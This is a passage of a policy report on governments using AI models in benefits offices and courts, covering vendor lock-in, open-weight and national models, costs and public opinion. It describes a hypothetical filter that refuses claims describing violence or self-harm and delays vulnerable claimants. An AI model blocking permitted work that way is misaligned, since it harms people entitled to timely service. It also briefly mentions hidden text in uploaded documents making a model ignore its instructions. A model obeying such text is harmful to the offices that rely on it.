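1. Rules that affect many people's rights should come from a legislature or from an authority that answers to one.
2. A model's training leads it to treat some facts as more important than others, such as a recent medical report over an old one.
3. No legislator or official chose these priorities, and the vendor probably didn't intend them either.
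4. So an office that relies on the model applies rules with no democratic origin.

Citron found that programmers trying to translate the law into Colorado's benefits software had in effect written new policy. Between September 2004 and April 2007, they built more than 900 incorrect rules into the software. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in the law. Another stopped food assistance for people with past drug problems, against state law.

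Caseworkers in Colorado reviewed the system's recommendations and issued the final decisions. Their experience weakens the argument that having an official make the final decision restores democratic control, because they could check a family's details but had little chance of spotting a wrong rule that produced a plausible answer.

An application form can also contain a hidden rule. In 2005, Florida's online benefits application had no option for relatives applying on a child's behalf. State law entitled them to apply, but the online form was the only way to do so, and staff could not override it.

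By changing its model, a company can influence far more decisions than any official could. Lazar points out that nobody used to be able to change bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts. The head of Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, could do it by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. If a vendor trained its model to be more sceptical of medical claims, every benefits office that used the new version could become stricter at about the same time.

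Frontline officials also make unwritten rules. Citron cites Evelyn Brodkin's research on how welfare staff settle on their own practices when official policy is ambiguous or contradictory. A model's tendencies are at least easier to measure and correct than those of a hundred officials. Supporters of automation also argue that it applies rules the same way to everyone, and equal treatment is part of legitimate government.

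This reply works only if the office looks for the model's tendencies and decides what to do about them. Suppose its tests show that the tool gives little weight to medical reports more than two years old. The office can instruct the tool to stop doing this, or it can adopt the rule, publish it and defend it in court. Either way, the office has made the choice and can answer for it. If nobody runs the test, the office is applying a rule that came from the vendor's training.

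Unlike the other arguments, this one applies to many tools that only draft, because leaving a physiotherapist's letter out of a summary is already a decision about what is relevant. It hardly applies to a tool that corrects the spelling in an official's own letter.

### Should a vendor be able to refuse?

A vendor's usage policy is a more deliberate form of private influence, and voters cannot remove a company's board as they can a government. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who objected during the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's limits to putting the American military's rules "in the hands of one private company".

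The same objection could arise in a benefits office. Suppose a parliament lets the office refuse the simplest claims automatically, but the vendor's policy requires a person to review every refusal. The vendor's rule may well be better, but only the parliament debated the question. The vendor would be overriding a lawful choice for which voters can hold the parliament responsible.

On the other hand, companies are ordinarily free to decline a sale, and a government normally has no right to a particular company's product. A refusal can also draw attention to an abuse that a more compliant supplier would have kept quiet. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, after thousands of its employees protested. Toh and Mullins describe the public debate about automated warfare that followed. The project continued because Palantir quickly took over the contract.

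Google's refusal was therefore a protest rather than a veto, since the government heard the objection, found another supplier and remained responsible for what it did. A refusal becomes a veto when an authority has no fallback, or when every capable vendor has the same policy. The vendors' terms then limit the state much as a law would, though no legislature has voted for them. An authority with a tested alternative is much less vulnerable to a vendor's refusal on principle.

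A vendor's limits on how its model is used are also an unreliable protection for citizens. Anthropic dropped most of its limits for the Pentagon, and another company might have dropped them all. Courts and legislation have to be the main safeguard against abuse.

Whether the authority can see a limit in advance also matters. It can read a published policy before it signs a contract, and the public can debate that policy. A refusal that comes from the model's training or from a filter appears only when somebody submits a file that triggers it. If a filter blocked 1% of the benefits office's claims because they described violence or self-harm, 400 people a month would have to wait for an official to process their claims by hand. They would be some of the most vulnerable claimants, and nobody would have decided that they should wait longer.

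A government could try to avoid a vendor's limits by dictating the model's outlook, and the American rules on "unbiased" AI were a step in that direction. Some control of this kind is proper. Most countries expect their public bodies to be politically neutral, as Rystrøm and colleagues note, so an office can tell its own tool not to comment on party politics. But it is dangerous for the government's conditions to reach the underlying model, because the vendor may sell the same model to newspapers, opposition parties and lawyers who sue the government. A ministry that could decide what counts as bias in training would influence the people who are supposed to hold it to account.

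### What people think of AI in public decisions

Opinion surveys show which of these worries people share, though they can't settle who has the right to rule. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a survey of more than 2,000 British adults, in which 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly and 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there. *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 17,000 people in 16 countries, in which 55.6% accepted most of the reasons they were offered for using algorithms in government. Women and people on low incomes were less supportive, and people on low incomes are also more likely to need benefits.

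People object much less to AI in decisions when a human stays in charge. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, describes a 2020 German experiment in which participants consistently judged fully autonomous decisions illegitimate but were more accepting of AI that supported a human. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), 264 people rated a legal decision as less fair when they believed an AI judge had made it, but rated a joint decision by a human and an AI much like a human one. *The rule of law or the rule of robots?* (Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative experiment in Kenya on AI law clerks, which advise a judge who then decides. Participants saw the AI's influence as no less legitimate than a human assistant's.

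These results fit the view that an official who actually makes the decision restores its link to democratic authority. But the participants read that a human was involved and had no reason to doubt it. Real claimants can't see whether the official read the file or just clicked "approve".

Researchers disagree more about how much people value explanations. Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, showed 1,213 American adults proposals for government algorithms with randomly varied features. People found a tool more acceptable when it came with an explanation of the decision, notice, the chance of a hearing and human supervision. An older German study of more than 3,000 people, *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, found that participants would give up transparency for small gains in effectiveness. It covered algorithms in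 policing and health care, which may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that people want an explanation and a hearing in their own case but care less about whether outsiders can inspect the algorithm.

People worry a great deal about dependence once someone points it out. Global Government Forum's *License to build* reports that over-reliance on technology was the most common concern about AI in welfare eligibility in a 2025 British survey. To test this reaction, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some read about human officials, and others read about AI that brought benefits such as greater efficiency. Another group read about the same benefits, followed by a warning that the state could come to depend on AI and lose its own skills.

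| What people read | Result |
|---|---|
| Human officials | Average trust in government 3.21; 45.4% felt a loss of control |
| AI with benefits | Average trust rose to 3.71, but the feeling of lost control also grew |
| AI with benefits and a warning about dependence | Trust fell below the level for human officials; 81.6% felt a loss of control |

Warnings that people could not properly challenge or scrutinise the AI had similar effects. Wuttke and colleagues call the risk "failure by success", because early improvements may win support for a system that people later resent. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, since participants answered straight after reading a one-sided warning and saw no reply to it. The warning was also about relying on AI in general, so it would apply to a state-owned model too.

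There is less evidence on whether people mind that a private company owns the model. Haim and Yogev expected tools built inside government to be more acceptable, but they don't highlight in-house development as an important feature. In a study that wasn't about AI, Chen, Kombo and colleagues told Kenyans that a new public service portal came from a company, the government or both. Hearing about the partnership did not increase trust in government, so a vendor's good reputation probably won't make people trust a ministry more.

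The company's nationality seems to matter more, at least in Britain. In Opinium's *Public attitudes to the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, only 4% of people wanted the government to rely mostly or entirely on foreign companies for AI, while 23% preferred an equal mix of British and foreign firms and 31% were unsure. Only 14% trusted foreign AI companies to keep public-sector data secure, while 46% distrusted them.

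## Would open-weight models reduce the dependence?

An authority that downloads an open-weight model no longer relies on the developer to keep providing access to it. The authority still needs chips, a data centre and people who can run the model, and the model may be weaker than one a vendor would sell it. For a single benefits office, the main obstacle is probably cost rather than model quality, because the strongest open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

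### What a copy of the weights gives an authority

A vendor cannot retire a model version that the benefits office has downloaded. The office could keep that version for as long as appeals against its decisions last, so an expert in a discrimination case could rerun old claims on it years later. The office would still have to revalidate whenever it adopted a newer model, but it would choose the date instead of having only 60 days' notice from a vendor.

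Tests are also easier to repeat, because nothing changes between two runs unless the office changes it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for scientific comparison because their vendors disclose too little. Choosing a tool requires less proof than that, but an office still can't repeat a test on a closed model after the vendor withdraws the version. With the weights, the office could also read the model's internal numbers, including the confidence signals that Sheng and Lu used to look for cases a new model would get wrong.

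With an open-weight model, the office can keep claim files and its secret test claims on machines it controls, so it doesn't have to trust a vendor's promise not to train on them.

An authority can also pay another company to host the model. Anyone with the hardware can run the same weights, so an authority that falls out with one host can move to another and keep its model. It should still run a small check after the move, because a host may use a compressed copy to save money. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models for the City of Amsterdam. A compressed copy of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B cost $0.35 per 1,000 prompts instead of $0.63, but its factuality rating fell from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale.

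### What the download leaves out

Developers of open-weight models rarely reveal how they made them. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A public authority could test such a model for bias but couldn't trace any bias to its source.

Access to the weights would also not show why a claim was refused, so the office would still have to rely on its own records and on rerunning claims with one fact changed.

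Nobody is obliged to fix an open-weight model for the office that runs it. If someone discovers that a sentence hidden in an uploaded document can make a model ignore its instructions, the vendor of a closed model can correct this for all its customers. An office with its own copy would have to add a filter, retrain the model or move to a newer release. It would also have to keep the surrounding software secure. Developers normally publish weights without any warranty, so the office has no one to sue unless it has paid an integrator for support.

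Developers of open-weight models don't promise to keep releasing them. Mozilla reports that a major American lab "returned to open weights" in the summer of 2026, which implies that it had stopped publishing them. If a developer stopped, the copies an authority already has would keep working but would fall further behind newer models each year.

### How far behind are they?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on 3 December 2026 using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

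Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, so authorities can now download a model that scores about as well as Claude Fable 5, the first closed model to reach that level. They lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in June, when Anthropic switched it off under a government order.

Other measures give similar or longer gaps.

| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A combined index of ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
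| Mozilla | Length of task that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably a better guide for a benefits office. Developers can tune a model to public questions, but not to the office's claims, which they have never seen.

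Even an eight-month gap between open-weight and closed models may not matter much, because public bodies rarely use the newest model. Most closed models last 12 to 18 months, and some American agencies need up to two years to award a contract. An authority halfway through the life of a pinned closed model may already be using a weaker model than the latest open-weight release.

Whether open models are good enough also depends on the work. Mozilla's conclusion that open and proprietary models can both do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours is too generous for benefits claims, even though a claim takes an official only half an hour. It is based on the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and an office can't refuse benefits with a tool that is wrong that often. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) makes the more modest prediction that open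 models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, which describes much of the work in a benefits office.

The office can only settle the question by testing both models on its own past claims. If the open-weight model gave the wrong recommendation on 6% of claims and the closed one on 5%, the office would get 400 more wrong recommendations a month with the open-weight model.

### Results in German and Dutch

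Two public-sector evaluations compared open and closed models on tasks closer to an official's work. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models for Bundesdruckerei, a technology company owned by the German state. The tasks were summarising German documents, using them to answer questions and extracting their topics. The only closed models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

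An open-weight model came first in each task. In summarising, Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.780 against 0.770 for GPT-4o Mini. In answering questions, Mistral Large 2.1 scored 0.704 against 0.692 for GPT-4o. Google's small Gemma2 9B led in topic extraction. Most of these leads are too small to mean much, since only 5% of neighbouring pairs in the question-answering ranking were statistically distinguishable. The results show that open-weight models could match closed models widely used in 2024 and 2025, but not that they match the closed models on sale now.

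The German results also show that a general ranking can be a very poor guide to how a model handles a particular kind of document. Mistral Small 3.1 was the best summariser on two sets of documents but came 27th on Swiss court decisions. Alibaba's Qwen3 4B was the best at answering questions on one set of short passages but came 20th on legal texts averaging about 5,500 words. Claim files are often long and partly legal, so a small model chosen for its average score could do poorly on them.

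In Amsterdam, a board of city staff helped choose what to measure. They cared about factuality, meaning correct answers, and honesty, meaning that a model admits when it can't answer.

| Model | Weights | Factuality (1–5) | Honesty (1–5) | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 4 | 1 | $0.87 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 4 | 3 | $1.55 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Closed | 3 | 2 | $0.09 |
| Qwen3 32B | Open | 4 | 2 | $0.63 |
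| Mistral Small 24B | Open | 3 | 3 | $0.15 |

GPT-5 scored highest on factuality but acknowledged its limits on only 14% of the honesty questions, compared with 41% for Mistral Small 24B. Samson and colleagues ran every model with as little reasoning as it allowed, which may have hurt GPT-5. Honesty is especially valuable in claims handling, where a tool should flag a missing medical report instead of guessing what it would have said. More expensive models were not reliably less biased, so an office has to test any model it buys for bias.

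### Who already runs them

Britain's Department for Business and Trade has run open-weight models for its analysts. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes uses such as analysing consultation responses and extracting data from long documents that were too sensitive for public AI tools. The first trial had 15 users and "no critical issues", and users liked it. Lambert gives no figures for accuracy or time saved.

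The department runs its models on an internal platform that has no access to the public internet but uses Amazon's cloud. It therefore avoids depending on a model vendor but still depends on an American cloud company. Its biggest difficulty was the cost of the graphics chips that large models need, so it shared them between teams and tried running larger models on smaller machines.

China has gone much further. On 10 February 2025, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, Shenzhen finished installing the full version on the city's government cloud, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Sixth Tone reported that the city's Futian district had 70 "AI-driven" public servants covering 240 administrative processes. One drafts administrative penalties within seconds of an official uploading the record of the case discussion. The Hong Kong Legislative Council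 Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet on Shenzhen's use of AI, describes another district with a cluster of ten local models and 40 applications.

Some justice bodies use DeepSeek to check officials' work. Global Times describes reviewers who draft a decision, remove private information and ask the model to assess the decision's logic and legal basis. They then compare the result with a manual review. *How DeepSeek is Revolutionizing China's Judicial System*, published by That's, reports that the justice bureau's system in the city of Zhanjiang sorted applications for administrative review with 92% accuracy, a figure that appears to be the bureau's own.

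The most striking Chinese result comes from Shenzhen's courts, but it may not involve DeepSeek. Judges there handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, according to *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026). The court built its system in 2024, before DeepSeek published R1, and Zheng doesn't name the model behind it. The number of cases also doesn't measure whether the judgments were right. China's Supreme People's Court introduced its own legal model, Faxin, in November 2024, according to *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026).

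Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, found that Shenzhen's judges first decide a case, then have a model write the reasoning, then revise it. The judge still makes the decision, but the model supplies arguments for a result already chosen. Running the model locally does not solve that problem.

The Cyberspace Administration of China responded to the rush to install DeepSeek with its *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). The guidelines tell county governments, in principle, to share the models and computing power of the government above them instead of building their own, and warn against redundant construction and forced use. They also tell departments to keep updating their models, so Chinese officials will have to revalidate them too, even though no vendor is retiring models.

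The closest case to a benefits office is the Canadian child-welfare agency where Moon and colleagues ran a model locally. Running it locally protected the case notes, but the model did not match the social workers' judgement.

### Licences and Chinese models

An open-weight model's licence can reimpose some of the conditions an authority hoped to avoid. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Google's Gemma 3 has a more restrictive licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4 doesn't grant rights to companies based in the European Union, and it is unclear how that exclusion applies to a public body there. A developer can't switch off a copy used in breach of its licence, but it can sue, and an authority shouldn't plan on breaking a contract.

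The model's country of origin raises a different problem. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* warns that DeepSeek hides important facts about Estonia's security, inserts Chinese propaganda and learns from users' questions. A copy on an isolated network sends nothing back to its developer, which removes the last concern. The bias remains, because it comes from training. It would hardly affect a claim about whether someone can walk 50 metres, but it could do serious harm in an asylum office that asked the model how China treats Uyghurs.

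In the German evaluation, DeepSeek R1 tied for first place in stating the positions of German political parties, but European models scored highest on most of the constitutional values tested. Only five of the 39 models were Chinese, so neither result is strong evidence. Testing also can't rule out behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden.

An authority that avoided Chinese models by choosing Amazon Ergo over Kimi K3.1 Pro would fall another 84 days behind on Raschka's measure, a delay few claims officials would notice. The disadvantage would be greater if the exclusion covered every foreign model, as the first draft of the American contract clause proposed.

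Will reports that more than 230 American companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, lobbied against limits on open-weight models in a July 2026 letter, arguing that such models protect users from lock-in. Nvidia has a commercial interest, since authorities that host their own models need its chips or a competitor's, but open-weight models do protect users from lock-in to the model vendor.

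### What it would cost the benefits office

Suppose a server able to run one of the strongest open-weight models costs £30,000 a month, including the staff who look after it, and can handle 120,000 claims, while a vendor charges £0.25 a claim. These figures are invented.

- break-even: £30,000 / £0.25 = 120,000 claims a month
- the office alone: £30,000 / 40,000 = £0.75 a claim
- three such offices sharing: £30,000 / 120,000 = £0.25 a claim

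If the office ran the server on its own, it would pay an extra £0.50 a claim, or £240,000 a year. Clearing the backlog from the five-week ban would take 6,250 hours, which costs £187,500 at £30 an hour. Even if such a ban happened once a year, the office would spend more than it saved in staff time. That comparison leaves out the harm to people waiting for their money, and preventing that harm might justify the expense. Sharing the server removes the extra cost, but the three offices would then have to agree on when to change models.

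Judging by the Amsterdam prices, self-hosting a large model could compare even worse with paying a vendor. If a claim needed 50 prompts like those in the Dutch tests, GPT-4o would cost about $0.08 a claim, or 6p at $1.30 to the pound. The £30,000 server would break even only at 500,000 claims a month. Real claim files may be much longer than the test documents, which would raise the vendor's price per claim and lower the break-even point.

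Smaller models are far cheaper to run, but the prices Samson and colleagues published understate what an office with its own chip would pay, because they count only the time each prompt keeps the chip busy. An office that used its chip eight hours a day, 20 days a month, would use it for 160 of the month's 720 hours, so each prompt would cost 4.5 times as much. That would raise the cost of Mistral Small 24B from $0.15 to about $0.68 per 1,000 prompts, which is still less than half the cost of GPT-4o but over seven times that of GPT-4o Mini.

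Many offices could get most of the protection for much less by keeping an open-weight model as a fallback. The benefits office could use a closed model every day, store an open-weight one that it had already tested on past claims, and rent a server to run it only when needed. Renting the server for five weeks would cost about £35,000, and three days of testing each quarter would add about £12,000 a year. The cloud company would have to be outside the reach of the government that imposed the ban. The office would also need to reserve the server in advance, because the banned vendor's other customers might all be looking for one in the same week.

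## Should the state build or own a model?

A government can protect its services against a vendor's withdrawal by downloading an open-weight model. If it builds its own, it is mainly paying for other things, such as published training data, better performance in languages with few speakers, and staff who know how models work. These may be worth the money for a country but would rarely be for a single benefits office. Public bodies that use national models in 2026 mostly use them to translate, summarise or help with drafting.

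### What a state can own

Publicly funded institutions can train a model themselves, as Swiss universities did with Apertus and Dutch research bodies did with GPT-NL. They choose the data, the licence and the release dates, but also pay the full cost.

A government can instead pay a national company to build the model. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University survey, describes how India's IT ministry chose Sarvam AI to develop a national model. South Korea chose five teams and gave them money and computing power. The government then has only the rights in its contract, and another company can buy the developer. Canada's Cohere, for example, has moved to acquire the German model developer Aleph Alpha.

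If the state owned shares in the company that carried a veto, it could block such a sale, but the shares wouldn't keep a service running if the company failed. For that, the state would need a step-in right, a clause that lets a customer take over a failing supplier's work. Governments often put such clauses in large outsourcing contracts. With a closed model, the clause would be useless unless the state could also get a current copy of the weights and the machines and staff to run them.

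Shared public computing is a more flexible investment because one machine can serve many projects. Lu and colleagues report that the arrival of the Alps supercomputer, which has 11,000 Nvidia chips, prompted the Apertus project. In 2024, Singapore set aside S$500 million for high-performance computing, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research*.

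Several countries can also build a model together. In December 2026 the European partnership OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B with its weights, training code, logs and much of its training data (WATTBA, 2026, *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt*). A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won a European competition to develop a far larger open model, with more than 400 billion weights (Monterie, 2026, *Ai-model met ruim 400 miljard parameters wint Europese ai-competitie*). Sharing spreads the cost, but the partners must agree on which languages to prioritise and when to replace the model.

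### Apertus in Switzerland

Two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Apertus language models in September 2025. EPFL's *Apertus* describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The team used only publicly available text, complied with websites' opt-out requests, and published its data and code along with the weights.

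EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* puts the public contribution at over 10 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) and CHF 20 million, but this supports a whole research programme. Lu and colleagues, some of whom led the work on Apertus, report about 6 million chip-hours for the larger model's final training run. A rough estimate of the cost uses the $2 an hour implied by published figures for China's DeepSeek V3:

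- final run: 6 million × $2 = $12 million
- with experiments and failed runs, at 1.2 to 4 times the final run: $14 million to $48 million

Salaries would come on top.

Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the original 70-billion-parameter Apertus model scored well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning on the team's own benchmarks. Federico Magnolfi, who works at Artificialy, a company that builds tools on Apertus, estimates that it was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Martin Jaggi, who co-leads the project, told the IT company ti&m that fully open models are a few months behind open-weight ones, which are a few months behind the leaders. Magnolfi's estimate is more convincing for Apertus itself, since his company would gain from a more favourable one.

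Version 1.5, released in July 2026, has narrowed the gap. The digital agency Liip found that it followed instructions better and more often declined to answer when it lacked information. But it still lagged behind commercial models in faithfulness, meaning that the sources support every part of an answer. This is the quality the benefits office would need most in a tool that summarises medical evidence.

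The clearest public use is in Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton whose staff translate confidential documents. Artificialy adapted the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model for them, and the canton runs it in its own data centre. About 100 employees were to test the tool first. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) reports that the model scored 90% in Artificialy's translation tests before this adaptation and 94% after it, against 91.4% for Meta's Llama Scout. The comparison somewhat favours Apertus, because Artificialy tuned it for the task and apparently tested Llama without such tuning. The results still show that a small public model can do a narrow job well.

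Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court offers its staff Apertus and Meta's Llama 3.3 through an internal assistant called ChatTF, which can also send questions to ChatGPT and Gemini after removing names. *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court* (Brunner, 2026), by the court's head of IT, lists summaries and translation among the uses and gives one rule as "No Drafting!" The court wants a language model for the Swiss justice system, trained on decisions and legal teaching. The court hears 7,000 to 8,000 appeals a year, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence*, so saving even a little time on each would add up.

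### SEA-LION in Singapore

Singapore first trained small models from scratch, then switched to adapting existing ones. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built the first SEA-LION models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, partly because the licence of Meta's first Llama model ruled out commercial use. Better open-weight models with looser licences soon appeared, and the team has since trained such models further on Southeast Asian text. This improves their handling of languages such as Khmer and Lao without the expense of training a general model from scratch.

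This approach needs far less computing. The 70-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION took about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly an eightieth of the Apertus run. A 9-billion-parameter version took 1,350, which would cost less than $3,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Data and people are the expensive parts. AI Singapore had to collect some text through field interviews and write its own tests for languages that lacked good ones.

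The National Research Foundation paid S$70 million (about US$51 million) for the programme, according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. The money covers SEA-LION and MERaLiON, a second family of models that specialises in speech.

SEA-LION's base model has changed with the market. The version with 70 billion weights used Llama, and a new version in November 2025 used Alibaba's Qwen, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Qwen version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights on a Southeast Asian test, though AI Singapore designed and ran the test itself. The May 2026 release, with 27 billion weights, still has Qwen in its name. So Singapore owns its adaptations but depends on foreign companies to keep publishing good base models. It has reduced this risk by also adapting Apertus.

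Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that the Monetary Authority of Singapore had used the national models to develop applications, but did not say which family of models it used. The country's courts instead worked on their small-claims tools with Harvey, which uses OpenAI's models. This mix fits the SEA-LION team's description of its model. Its spokesman Mark Pereira said in GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that SEA-LION would not be a single solution for everything and that it matters most where language and culture are important.

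### GPT-NL in the Netherlands

The Dutch economic affairs ministry allocated €13.5 million for GPT-NL, according to CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026). The research organisation TNO is building it with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, an IT cooperative of universities and research institutes. They train only on data whose owners have given permission, and they pay news publishers for their articles. The permission requirement leaves them with much less text than Apertus used. A GPT-NL presentation (2026) lists about 540 billion tokens, less than a twenty-fifth of Apertus's total, and 88 Nvidia chips.

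GPT-NL's results so far are modest, in line with its budget. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that the beta version beats older models such as GPT-3 at summarising. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so beating it is little evidence that GPT-NL could replace the commercial models that Dutch officials use now.

The pilots should give better evidence on that, because they compare GPT-NL with existing tools. One tests it in Gem, a virtual assistant that nearly 30 municipalities use to answer residents. Another tests it in HIP, which helps civil servants write letters in plain language, including letters about debts and benefits. TNO's policy for internal work is that staff use Copilot, a commercial tool, unless the data are too sensitive.

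The GPT-NL project had expected ten pilot organisations by spring 2026. In late June CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026) named four partners: the national library, the interior ministry, TNO and the forensic institute. It said a public version was expected at the end of the year.

| | Apertus | SEA-LION | GPT-NL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | Over 10 million chip-hours and CHF 20 million, for a wider programme | S$70 million, shared with a speech model | €13.5 million |
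| Starting point | From scratch | Other developers' open-weight models, since version 2 | From scratch |
| Scale | 8 and 70 billion weights | 27 billion weights in the May 2026 release | About 540 billion tokens of training text |
| Public users in 2026 | Ticino; Federal Supreme Court (pilot) | Monetary Authority of Singapore, with one or both national models | Interior ministry, forensic institute and national library, all testing |

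### What public ownership adds

The strongest reason to build is that the public can find out what went into the model. If the benefits office found that a tool built on Apertus treated one group of claimants worse, researchers could search the model's training data for the cause, which they can't do with Qwen or Claude. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that his team had adapted Apertus because of this openness.

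Control over when a model is retired is a weaker reason to build one, since an authority can keep running any model it has downloaded. A public model doesn't always provide that control. GPT-NL's developers release its weights on request, for a fee that covers their running costs, and are preparing a hosted service. An authority that used the hosted version could lose access to the model it had tested if TNO replaced it with a new one. A public vendor may give longer notice than a company, but the authority should still put the notice period in a contract.

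Public developers also fall behind schedule. Jaggi expected a new, stronger base model in late 2026, but Swissinfo reports that the official roadmap now lists Apertus 2.0 for 2027.

Lokke Moerel, a law professor who advised GPT-NL, argues that a country that builds nothing remains dependent and has "no negotiating position". This is partly right, but while several vendors compete, a weaker public model will barely affect the price the benefits office pays. It strengthens the state's position much more if all the strong vendors become unavailable together, for example after a wider version of the June 2026 export order, or if companies stop publishing open weights. A state that has kept a skilled team can then improve its own model, while one that has only downloaded models can just keep using the last one it has.

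Lu and colleagues argue that a government that waits to train models falls behind in skill, because people learn to train models mainly by training them. They call this "capability debt". They also think a government can usefully start small, by paying for test sets and trial runs now and deciding about a full model later.

### Cost and customers

Suppose a national model costs £12 million a year for staff, data and computing, and a vendor charges the benefits office £0.25 a claim. These figures are invented.

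- claims needed to match the vendor's price: £12 million / £0.25 = 48 million a year
- claims at the benefits office: 12 × 40,000 = 480,000 a year
- offices of that size needed: 100

This leaves out the cost of running the model. It is also somewhat unfair, since the same model could translate for a migration office and support university research. But a public model needs many users to be good value, and it has to win them from products that officials already like. Lu and colleagues cite a market report in which 88% of business spending on access to models went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

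A public model needs funding after its first release, because without updates it soon looks outdated to users who see newer commercial models. Moerel thinks the Netherlands is good at experiments but reluctant to keep funding them. If a government paid for one version and then stopped, its authorities would have an ageing model and no successor.

Low demand could tempt ministers to make public bodies use the national model. Suppose the benefits office handles 40,000 claims a month, and the national model gives the wrong recommendation on 8% of them, compared with 5% for the closed model. Making the office switch would produce 1,200 more wrong recommendations a month, harming claimants for the sake of industrial policy. Neither Switzerland nor Singapore requires its public bodies to use the national model for everything.

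### Who decides what the model says?

Lu and colleagues list "agenda-setting power" among the advantages of building, because whoever owns a model influences which views of history or national identity it presents as reasonable. A critic of state models could cite the same power as an objection. Antoine Bosselut, who co-leads the Apertus project and is quoted by Brunner, argues that the Swiss must build such systems themselves if they want them to meet Swiss society's expectations. This argument is appealing when universities build the model and publish everything, but it would sound different coming from a government that was restricting its press.

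In a benefits case, the state is also the claimant's opponent. The benefits office already influences the model through its prompt, which a tribunal can read. If the state also trained the model, a ministry could make it more sceptical of medical claims, and a tribunal couldn't detect this by reading the prompt. A private vendor could do the same, but it has less reason to because it doesn't pay the benefits.

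Institutions such as statistics offices and public broadcasters must serve the state without obeying its ministers, so they are usually made independent. A public model could be protected in the same way, with a fixed budget for several years, a governing body that ministers can't dismiss at will, and published training data. Courts would need particular care, because judges who used a model controlled by the executive would depend on one of the parties in every case against the government.

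### Do "sovereign" products deepen the dependence?

A state that trains its own model still has to buy chips. Apertus and GPT-NL were both trained on Nvidia chips, and American export controls have already delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Many governments also buy products that companies advertise as "sovereign", which usually means the data and machines stay in the country.

Meinhardt and colleagues examined such offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and some smaller companies. They found that the large companies' products give governments more control over data and computing but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence, and in some cases may deepen it.

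The products differ a great deal. By June 2026, Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries. A country that builds everything around them would have to rewrite a lot of code to switch to another company's chips. OpenAI had 18 country partnerships, some of which include local data centres, but partners can't inspect or modify its models. OpenAI has also decided on its own to shelve its large British data-centre project.

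Cloud companies sell different degrees of separation.

| Type of cloud | Who operates it | What remains foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud with extra controls on data | The American company | Ownership, operation and legal exposure |
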